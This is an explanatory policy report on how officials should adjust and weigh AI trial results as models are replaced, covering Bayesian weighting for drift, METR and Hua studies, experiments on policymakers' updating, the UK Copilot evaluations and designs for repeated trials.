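A health ministry might find a trial with ordinary patients and doctors like its own, but the company may have since replaced the AI system that was tested. Some officials would discard the result because they think it no longer applies once the model is replaced, while others would keep it and adjust it for what has changed. The basic updating rule allows this adjustment, but it requires an estimate of how much AI's effect changes in a year, and there is little evidence for any particular estimate.

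### A term for age

The version of the rule for a new setting already counts chance error (*s*²) and between-study variation (*τ*²). To allow for drift, let *q* be the extra variance that each year of change adds, and *t* the trial's age in years. The weight on the trial is then

$$w=\frac{v}{v+s^2+\tau^2+qt}$$

and the official's best guess moves to *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*). This treats drift as a random walk, in which the effect moves a little each month in a direction nobody can predict. The variance grows in proportion to time, so the typical distance drifted after four years is twice the distance after one.

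Here *m* and *v* have to describe what the official would believe about today's AI without the trial. An old trial counts for less only when the official has newer evidence to weigh against it. If the official's other beliefs are as old as the trial, drift makes them all equally out of date, so the best guess stays where the trial left it and only the uncertainty grows.

METR's early-2025 trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI, is a good test case. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because halving and doubling are then equal and opposite. On that scale the slowdown is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.079. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions: a prior standard deviation of 0.3, a *τ* of 0.22 and a *q* of 0.09. This value of *q* means that AI's effect on task time typically changes by about 30% in a year. The example also assumes that, without the trial, the official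 would expect today's tools to cut task time by 20%.

| What the official allows for | Weight on the trial | Best guess for task time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error only | 0.94 | 16% longer |
| Chance error and variation between settings | 0.62 | 2% longer |
| Both, plus one year of drift | 0.38 | 7% shorter |
| The same, for an infinitely large trial | 0.39 | 6% shorter |

An official reading METR's result a year later should have given it almost exactly the same weight even if the trial had included an unlimited number of developers. By December 2026, about a year and a half after the trial ended, the weight falls to 0.32.

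Still, the year-old trial moves the official's best guess from a 20% saving to a 7% saving, so on these assumptions discarding it would be a mistake. The new guess is very rough. For a team nobody has studied, the 95% range runs from about half the usual time to about 75% longer than usual.

### Realistic values for variation and drift

The weight on METR's result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time and gives the weight when the result is new and as it ages.

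| Assumptions | New | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Settings vary less (*τ* = 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Settings vary more (*τ* = 0.31) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Slower drift (*q* = 0.01) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Faster drift (*q* = 0.36) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Surer prior (standard deviation 0.15) | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Less sure prior (standard deviation 0.6) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

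An official with very little other evidence should give even a two-year-old trial more than half the weight, because the alternative is to rely on a guess.

The *τ* of 0.22 comes from a published reanalysis of METR's trial, which treats the trial as one of many that somebody might have run. The analyst estimated how much results vary between trials by using data from fields with many trials. The typical standard deviation between studies was about 0.22 in 276 medical meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several studies) from the Cochrane database, and about 0.31 in six economic meta-analyses.

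According to the reanalysis, the probability is between 66% and 79% that early-2025 AI slowed developers down on average across all the settings METR might have chosen. It would be about 99% if chance were the only source of error. Under one version of the medical assumptions, a repeat in a new setting could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from half to about 2.4 times as long as usual, even with the same AI models.

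A *τ* of 0.22 may be too low for AI. The analyst suspects that AI's effects vary more than those of medical treatments, because AI assists people with some tasks and does others for them. A deliberately vague prior gave an average *τ* of 0.67, which would cut the year-old trial's weight to 0.14. But an official can justify a smaller figure if the team in question resembles METR's developers, who had years of experience on a large, mature project. Medical trials mostly measure things other than task time, so the 0.22 borrowed from them is a starting point at best.

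Evidence for *q* is even more limited. METR's two developer trials allow a crude check, assuming they were about seven months apart. After subtracting chance error, the change among the returning developers implies a *q* of about 0.19, and the difference between the original group and the new recruits implies about 0.06. Each figure rests on a single comparison using data that METR considers unreliable, and the new recruits also worked on different projects. The illustrative 0.09 is therefore plausible, but so are values several times larger or smaller.

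### The direction of drift

A random walk makes improvement and deterioration equally likely, which is a strange thing to assume about AI. An official who expects the effect to change by *b* a year on average can adjust the old result before weighing it, so that the best guess becomes

$$m+w\,(x+bt-m)$$

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites an estimate that each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The estimate comes from experiments in which people did set tasks in consulting, data analysis and management. If the official uses that figure for *b*, the best guess after one year goes from 7% shorter to 10% shorter. If the official instead takes the change among METR's returning developers at face value and assumes it continued at the same pace, the best guess becomes 27% shorter. The choice of *b* can therefore change the best guess more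 than refining *τ* does.

Some decisions depend only on the direction of the correction. If later models can do everything that earlier ones could, a finding that a model can do something is a lower bound on what its successors can do. A safety institute that saw a 2025 model reliably guide novices through a dangerous procedure would have reason to worry about the 2026 models without running another trial.

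Null results can go out of date quickly. If a trial leaves an official 95% sure that AI can't yet give novices a certain skill, and each new release has a 20% chance of changing that, the official should be only about 49% sure after three releases. How long a null result lasts also depends on how close the model came. If it failed at every step, several things have to improve before novices succeed. If it failed mostly on one piece of advice, as the mid-2025 models often did when Active Site's novices asked about DNA fragments, a single release could be enough.

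A positive result from a small trial may have been luck, and the release of newer models doesn't make that result more reliable.

People may lose access to a model's ability even when that ability is well established, for example because a company adds safeguards. Hua reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks, one in five runs of Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, which is largely why Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points. A regulator worried about misuse should still treat the underlying ability as a lower bound, since an attacker may get around the safeguards, but an ordinary user may find the newer product less helpful than its predecessor for some work.

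A model can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to it for 19 days. Nobody can cut off access to a model whose weights are already public, so a dangerous ability in an open-weight model is a much firmer lower bound on what people can do with AI.

Uplift can fall even as an AI system improves, because it also depends on how well people do without the system. If 25% of people succeed at a task with a specialised AI system and 5% succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If two years later 35% succeed with a better version, but 20% succeed without it because free chatbots have also improved, the uplift has fallen to 15 points. A department deciding whether to pay for the system should consider the smaller uplift, while a safety institute should care more that the success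 rate without the system has quadrupled.

Trials that measure a product's benefits are especially vulnerable to changes in the product. In April 2026, according to Hua, a quality problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, affected people using two models for several days. A company can also redesign a tutoring app in a way that makes pupils enjoy it more but learn less. A school that bought the app because of a good trial result can't assume the current version teaches as well as the one the researchers tested.

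### Correcting from a trend in capability

Some officials might hope to estimate *b* from a graph of AI progress. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. The horizon has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for years, so in principle an official could look up how much it has grown since a trial and adjust the result to match.

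Steady trends can still produce bad forecasts. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra guessed higher because progress might have sped up. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered 24 hours much too low and expected more than 100.

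Opus 4.6, released in February, changed Cotra's mind. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had too few long tasks to test such a model properly. Only 19 tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. An official who used this estimate to adjust an old trial's result would have added a large new error while trying to remove another.

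The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR's original analysis treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although some figures came from a few attempts or from guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for those errors and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

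Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A correction that gives models the same credit for every doubling would give them too much in some periods and too little in others.

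METR's reports from November 2026 make trend-based correction look harder still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks needing judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

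The difference may arise because companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success and works best where a computer can check the answer. It suits coding and mathematics well, but not choosing a research direction. A trend based mostly on checkable tasks may therefore be a fair guide for adjusting the results of a bug-fixing trial, but it would probably exaggerate how much models have improved at policy advice since an earlier trial.

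The pace of progress may also be changing. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, estimates ranged from 13 to 35 months for how much progress at the earlier pace a year there would now equal. According to Lorica, METR's main estimate falls from 2 times the earlier pace to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An official who corrects a 2025 trial using the trend from 2019 to 2025 may therefore correct too little, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

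### From better models to more finished work

Even with a perfect measure of model progress, the official would still have to estimate how much better models improve what people achieve with them. Fable 5's suspension gave Hua an unusual chance to study this. When the directive took effect, most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8 and kept working on much the same projects. Opus 4.8 was the weaker model, scoring about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark.

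Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days. Among the Fable 5 users, that share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, the stronger model, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

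Five model upgrades during 2026 gave a similar result. Developers who switched to the newer model had a merge rate 0.9 points lower the following week, which again was not statistically significant. In the upgrades where both models had published SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer one scored 5 to 18 points higher. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do, so the hard problems that separate the models on a benchmark rarely come up.

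This is good evidence against converting benchmark points directly into estimates of finished work, but weaker evidence that newer models make no difference. Developers merged their own work in 95% of a sample of pull requests, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied. About 95% of requests already succeeded before the upgrades, which left little room for improvement. A developer could also finish the same work in half the time and have the same merge rate.

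Hua's count of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% relative to the count for developers who didn't switch, with an interval from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise. Anthropic released five new Opus models between February and September 2026. If each upgrade added 2.4%, output would rise by 13% in total, and if each added 10.2%, the top of the interval, it would rise by 63%. The study therefore can't rule out quite rapid drift over a year, even though it found no clear change at any single upgrade.

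### METR's fixed-task pilot

In February, METR (2026) suggested experiments on fixed tasks as one of several alternatives to letting developers choose their own work. In its 30 November pilot, people randomly assigned Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight hours. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

With this design, researchers can measure drift rather than guess at it. Every participant has AI and METR chooses the task, which avoids much of the selection that made its late-2025 trial unreliable. If the company keeps the older model available, researchers can repeat the comparison whenever a new model appears.

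The 1.8 ratio compares the time two groups needed to reach a single level of performance, and a different level could give a different ratio. Suppose people with an older model have made a script 50% faster after five hours and 52% faster after eight. A newer model that gets people to 52% in 4.4 hours saves them 3.6 hours, but the older group was only two percentage points short of that level after five hours. Optimisation often slows down like this as people use up the easy improvements. To judge the newer model's value, an official needs to see both groups' progress over the full eight hours.

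The pilot also can't show whether either model helps more than working without AI. If a reliable earlier trial had compared Opus 4.6 with no AI on the same sort of task, an official could multiply that trial's ratio by the pilot's to estimate Fable 5's effect. METR's early-2025 trial can't fill this role because its developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and several of the comparisons needed to connect those models to Opus 4.6 are missing. Each added comparison also adds error. Three comparisons with standard errors of 0.15 on the log scale would have a combined standard error of 0.26, only slightly less than the 0.3 of drift that the illustrative *q* allows for a year. A single comparison between the original model and the newest would be much more precise.

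Comparing an older model with a newer one among today's users would correct only for the change in model. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also described shifting baselines and changes in users' skill, and a trial run today can't reproduce the skills and habits people had when the older model was new. Today's users may have learned habits from better models that help them with the old one, or that make them worse at catching its mistakes.

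A fixed task also leaves out changes in what people choose to do. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguished three measures of AI's effect: the effect on old tasks (those people would do in a typical day without AI), the effect on new tasks (those they do once they have AI), and the increase in the value of their work. The increase in value should be at least as large as the effect on old tasks and no larger than the effect on new tasks.

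Suppose a programmer without AI spends two hours a day writing tests and six hours planning, and AI halves the time for tests but doesn't help with planning. The old day's work now takes seven hours instead of eight, a 1.14-fold speed-up. The programmer then starts writing more tests, spending five hours a day on them and three on planning. Without AI, this new day's work would take 13 hours instead of eight, so the speed-up is 1.6-fold. The value of the programmer's work has probably risen by a factor between the two, since the extra tests weren't worth writing before. A trial with a fixed task can measure a speed-up near either figure, depending on which task its organisers pick.

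The choice of task may also explain why METR and Hua got different results. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came out only about four months apart, yet METR measured a 1.8-fold speed-up between them, while Hua found almost no difference in merged work between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Some of this difference arose because Opus 4.8 was closer to Fable 5 in ability. But METR's participants could keep improving their script for eight hours, which gave a better model many chances to help. Most of Hua's developers were submitting changes that they would soon have merged with either model. An official correcting an old trial should therefore base the correction on the change between models measured on similar work, and should expect a much smaller correction where the older model was already good enough.

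## How officials respond to trial results in practice

Correcting for small samples, different tasks and newer models takes some care, and officials may not do it unprompted. Several research teams have run experiments on how officials respond to evidence, though none used results about AI. The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot provide a real example that does involve AI.

### Vivalt and Coville's experiments

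The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which lend to developing countries, hold week-long workshops where officials and researchers plan evaluations together. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people at these workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video. About a fifth were policymakers from government agencies, and the rest were researchers or policy practitioners, such as the banks' own staff.

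Participants imagined a programme to raise school enrolment in a place where it was already 90%. They used sliders to spread probability over 15 ranges of possible effects, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. This recorded both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw results from two imaginary studies. Participants were randomly assigned to see results that included one either two points above or two points below their own expectation, and that came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. They then set the sliders again.

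People gave good news more weight than bad. When the news was good, they moved about 17 percentage points more of the distance from their prior to the result. But only 55% of answers moved towards the result without overshooting it. Among those answers, the difference was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

People also paid too little attention to the width of the interval, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. The evidence for this is weaker, since only one of their three main comparisons was statistically significant. After reading six studies, a simulated person with both biases expected a gain of 4.5 points, when correct updating would have given 4.1. The more serious error was false certainty, as the person's 95% range was 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

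Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no clear difference in how biased the two groups' updating was, so having researchers interpret the results instead might not help much.

The participants took some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided a sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. The share they gave to cash transfers was 8.4 percentage points lower when the intervals reached 5 points either side of the estimates instead of 2. Vivalt and Coville roughly calculate that it would have been 14.5 points lower if people had read the wide intervals correctly.

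A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that many people don't understand intervals. Participants were willing to pay more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although the two contain the same information. Their offers were closer to correct when they saw sample sizes instead. Someone updating correctly would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw intervals, and 26 and 15 with the equivalent sample sizes.

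### The same biases with a small AI trial

In the earlier example, a trial with a standard error of 10 points shows a gain of 20, and an official's estimate rises from zero to 10. An official who neglects variance might treat the standard error as 5, raise the estimate to 16 and be too sure of it.

The mistake also makes the next trial less useful. Suppose a better trial, with a standard error of 5, finds no gain. The first official's estimate falls to about 3 points, while the second official's falls only to about 9. Vivalt and Coville worry about this pattern because large studies often follow small pilots, and officials may have made up their minds before the large study is done.

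A department promoting AI would welcome a large time saving. If one trial found that a coding tool saved time and an equally precise trial found that it wasted the same amount, the department would probably conclude that the tool helps somewhat.

Vivalt and Coville's experiment can't show which bias, if any, a safety regulator would have, because the good news in it was always the larger effect. In a trial of whether AI helps novices make a virus, a larger effect is worse news. A regulator who leans towards comforting results would make too much of Active Site's null result, while one who leans towards large effects would make too little of it. A regulator who has spent years arguing for safeguards may even welcome evidence of danger.

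### Brazilian mayors and large studies

Evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of municipalities. In their first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own area. The researchers then offered each official the result of one real randomised trial, disclosing only its location and number of participants. Officials could pay for the result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

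The officials paid more for larger studies and changed their beliefs more after reading them, though apparently less than the updating rule requires. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Of those who said they preferred large studies, 59% mentioned statistical precision as a reason. The officials did not distinguish between trials in rich and poor countries. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

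The second experiment measured what governments did. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about trials of reminder letters to taxpayers, and 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, so the average effect of an invitation was roughly 4 points.

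So a short briefing can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap and easy to carry out. But nobody tested recommending the letters without mentioning any research, so the mayors may have responded more to the suggestion than to the evidence.

American local officials seem to care much less about a trial's sample size than about the size of its effect. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) showed 1,713 of them pairs of imaginary programmes, each with 15 randomly varied details, and asked which they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Raising the sample size from 20 to 5,000 participants added only 3.2 points, and statistical significance added 4.2. Officials were not detectably more likely to recommend a programme tested in a randomised experiment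 than one assessed by a focus group.

The Americans had to weigh 15 things about each study, while the mayors knew only two, which may be why the Americans overlooked sample size. A real briefing on an AI trial is probably closer to what the Americans saw. The officials who took part may also be unusual, since only 0.7% of those the researchers emailed responded.

Officials also rated a study that found a large effect as more trustworthy than one that found no effect, even when everything else was the same. This habit is dangerous with small trials, where a large estimate is more likely to be exaggerated.

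The year of the study, which ranged from 1981 to 2022, also made little difference to how officials responded. This could be sensible for these programmes, since free legal help for tenants may work much as it did decades ago. If officials treat AI trials the same way, they will give far too much weight to results on models that were replaced long ago.

### Presentation and the size of an effect

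The same result can look more or less impressive depending on the units. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the summary gave a percentage change instead of percentage points. For example, LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to 17%, which an adviser could have reported as a gain of 12 percentage points or an increase of 240%.

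Officials also have trouble judging how much a larger benefit is worth. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested this with 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies (figures from the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*). Each employee read descriptions of six imaginary programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered. The employees then gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each programme.

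Toma and Bell's estimate implies that officials would pay only about twice as much for a programme with ten times the benefit. Showing them two similar programmes side by side raised that to about four times. An "impact calculator", which converted the total cost into an annual cost per person, raised it to a little over three times. The calculator used only figures that the officials already had, so some of their insensitivity to impact must have come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Without help, 500 members of the public were less sensitive to impact than the officials, but they improved by a similar amount with it.

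These findings are compatible with Spohn and colleagues' result, because an official can be strongly drawn to anything with a "large effect" and still struggle to tell a large benefit from one ten times larger.

A calculator for AI tools could show the cost of each hour saved. If a licence costs £20 a month and saves 26 minutes a day over 20 working days, each hour saved costs about £2.30. If the true saving is 5 minutes a day, each hour costs £12. But the calculator would make officials respond more strongly to whatever figure someone entered, without showing how reliable that figure is. A briefing should therefore show the calculation for both ends of a plausible range.

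In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt recommends presenting plenty of data when results are unwelcome, because people in her experiments changed their beliefs more when they saw more detailed statistics.

### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Officials faced most of these problems in the UK government's Copilot trials. The Government Digital Service ran the cross-government trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits and jobcentres, took part and published their own evaluations. DWP's is *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). These two evaluations overlap with the cross-government report, so the three don't count as independent findings.

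| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey responses | 300 one-week diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Comparison group | None | None for the diaries | Staff without licences |
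| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per document drafted to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day |

The 26 minutes came from a single survey question. Users chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. With so many responses, the chance error can't have been more than about 0.7 minutes either way. Teaching officials to look at confidence intervals, or to prefer large samples, would only have made them trust this number more. The main uncertainties are whether people can judge how much time they save, which the developers in METR's trial could not, and how much time was saved by the nearly two-thirds of licence holders who didn't answer. If none of them saved any time, the average would be about nine minutes.

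The business and trade department ran a much smaller evaluation but asked better questions. Participants recorded in a diary whether they used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If either answer was no, analysts counted the time as a loss. That turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image into a loss of half an hour, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6.

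The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst score the work blind. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, against 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. But they took 25 minutes to analyse data in Excel, against 21, and their work was less accurate. They made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the people without Copilot scored 5. Eleven people are too few to establish how large these differences usually are, but the results give a reason to doubt the time savings on data analysis that people reported in their diaries.

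The Department for Work and Pensions went further by surveying staff without licences and adjusting for differences in grade, job and keenness on AI. But the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and every outcome was self-reported. The department's estimate of 19 minutes saved is probably more credible than the cross-government survey's 26, but the comparison group may not explain the whole difference. The department tested only office staff and added up savings on eight routine tasks, whereas the cross-government survey asked about the day as a whole.

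None of the three trials established whether departments got more done. The Government Digital Service could not determine how people spent the time they saved. The business and trade department found no evidence of higher productivity, but explained that measuring productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. That explanation is missing from the report's summary. Within a few weeks, Civil Service World ran the headline that the trial had found "no productivity improvement", treating the lack of evidence as a finding that productivity had not improved.

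### What ministers and departments did next

Ministers announced the cross-government result on 2 June 2025 in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), which praised the trial's "robust methodology" and "eye-opening findings". The statement mentioned that 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, but not that the trial lacked a comparison group. It also presented the 26 minutes as time saved, although users had only estimated it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was just as confident in ITPro's report: "AI tools are saving civil servants time every day."

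The statement's plans were more careful than its language. A new AI adoption unit would continue the work and consider a range of tools. The government would next focus on the groups with the highest and lowest savings and track the benefits in more depth.

The business and trade department was cautious too. In a blog post that September, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, Thomas and Woolgar (2025) said the findings would feed into internal recommendations and that the department was also assessing value for money and environmental impact. They announced no decision on buying more licences.

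The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, before any of the three reports came out. Its own trial had covered only the paid version, which can search the department's documents, so the evaluation can't be used to judge whether the decision was right. Going ahead without the evidence was still defensible, because the free version had no licence fee and the department could withdraw it.

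NHS England later made a much larger commitment. In June 2026, it began giving the paid version of Copilot to 505,000 staff, after a trial with 30,000 people that reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). It is unclear how much that figure influenced the decision.

Microsoft added AI agents to Copilot during the 2024 trial, too late for the evaluators to study them. From 9 December 2026, it will also switch on Anthropic's Claude models by default for UK users (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). A department that cites the 26-minute figure in 2027 will be relying on people's impressions of a rather different tool.

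### Untested questions about AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey about Active Site's result is the closest anyone has come to testing how beliefs change after an AI trial. But the respondents were forecasters and scientists, not officials, and they all saw the same result, so the survey can't show whether people respond differently to good and bad news, or to precise and noisy results.

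It is also unknown whether officials allow for differences between settings. Vivalt and Coville described their imaginary studies as replications so that participants would have no reason to consider such differences. When they asked people to explain their answers, hardly anyone mentioned context.

No experiment has tested whether officials discount a trial result once the company has replaced the model. Researchers could study this fairly easily by giving officials the same one-page summary of an AI trial, telling a random half that a newer model had since come out, and asking everyone what they expected from the tool on sale today. If both groups gave the same answers with the same certainty, whoever writes the briefing would have to adjust for the newer model on the officials' behalf.

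## How separate trials can add up to lasting evidence

Officials would have fewer corrections to make if researchers planned AI trials as a series. Most teams choose their own tasks, outcomes and models, so when two trials get different results, it is hard to tell why. METR's two developer trials, for example, used different tools, mostly different participants and different pay rates.

A later trial can build on an earlier one much more easily if researchers arrange five things:

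- Common tasks. If two teams give novices different laboratory work, a gap between their success rates may only mean that one team's work was harder.
- Common outcomes. Nobody can average a trial that counts people who finish with one that counts minutes saved.
- A reference model. In every round, some participants use the same older model.
- Recorded model versions. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about planning a cybersecurity study around a model that then began refusing more requests under the same name. The team could no longer get the earlier version.
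- Published null results. If teams publish only their significant results, the published average will be too high, as it was for nudges.

### Three trials that share a reference model

Suppose a safety institute tests novices on the same laboratory task three times, six months apart, with new participants each time. In the first round, half work without AI and half use the newest publicly available model, which becomes the reference model. In later rounds, half use the reference model and half use whatever is newest by then. The table gives invented success rates.

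| Round | No AI | Reference model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | Same as reference |
| Second | Not tested | 26% | 38% |
| Third | Not tested | 30% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the newest model's results would conclude that a year of AI progress had raised success from 20% to 50%. But success with the reference model also rose, from 20% to 30%, and that model hadn't changed. If *N* is the success rate with the newest model, *R* is the rate with the reference model, and the subscripts give the round, the whole rise splits into two parts:

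$$N_3-R_1=(N_3-R_3)+(R_3-R_1)$$

The models differ by 20 points in the third round, so the model accounts for 20 points of the rise. The other 10 points come from the participants or from the way the institute ran the sessions.

The estimate of the models' share is more reliable than the estimate of the participants' share because random assignment supports it. With 100 people in each group, the interval for the models' share runs from about 7 to 33 points, and the interval for the participants' share runs from about 2 points worse to 22 points better. People were not randomly assigned to rounds, so the later recruits may have been more able. A short test without AI at the start of every round would help to check that.

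The institute can also estimate how much the newest model adds over no AI by adding the first round's 10 points to the third round's 20. This assumes the reference model still adds 10 points, which could be wrong if people have become better at the task without AI. Bringing back an unaided group every few rounds would test the assumption.

A fixed reference also guards against what one of the practitioners called a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison keeps moving and hides a large change. Suppose each of six new models has a success rate 4 points higher than the previous model's, and researchers compare each model only with the previous one, with a standard error of 5 points. Each trial will probably show no clear difference, although the sixth model is 24 points better than the original. A direct comparison with the original would almost certainly show the improvement.

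The main drawback of reusing an older model as a reference is that many participants spend weeks using a model that nobody would now choose. Testing several new models at once reduces the share of participants who have to do this. With four new models, the most efficient reference group is about twice the size of each of the others, so it takes a third of the participants instead of the half it would take with one new model. METR's fixed-task pilot already compared an older model with a newer one, and a second round that included the same older model would turn the pilot into a series.

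### A trial every six months

Righetti's essay for METR contains the most developed proposal for a series of trials. AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is far too short for a trial like Active Site's. He proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each release, and that a separate programme of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do with AI.

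The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the costs of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps rule out a risk. He thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies could pool the funding, or government safety institutes could run the trials.

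The budget might need to be larger than the Active Site figure suggests. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and it would have needed about 500 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of that size would cost $6.2 million. The actual cost should be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed.

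Two trials a year would also be slow to show whether a benchmark predicts uplift. If each trial paired one measure of uplift with one benchmark score, there would be six pairs after three years. With so few, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Testing several models in each trial would supply more pairs, and Righetti expects adding a model to be straightforward once the participants are there.

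He limits the plan to models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The plan does not suit a release that nobody can reverse, or a danger too great to tolerate until the next trial. When officials need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. Running a reference group throughout would ensure that the trial always had a current comparison, but the trial would need a permanent staff.

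### Smaller tests between full trials

A department can't run a full trial every time a supplier updates a tutoring app. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* sets out a cheaper routine for social programmes. The organisation first waits until the product is stable and runs one full trial against a group without it. It then randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one (an A/B test) and adds any improvement to the original estimate. J-PAL's *Test, learn, adapt* explains that such tests can be quick and cheap because they often measure things a programme already records, such as attendance, and so can do without expensive surveys.

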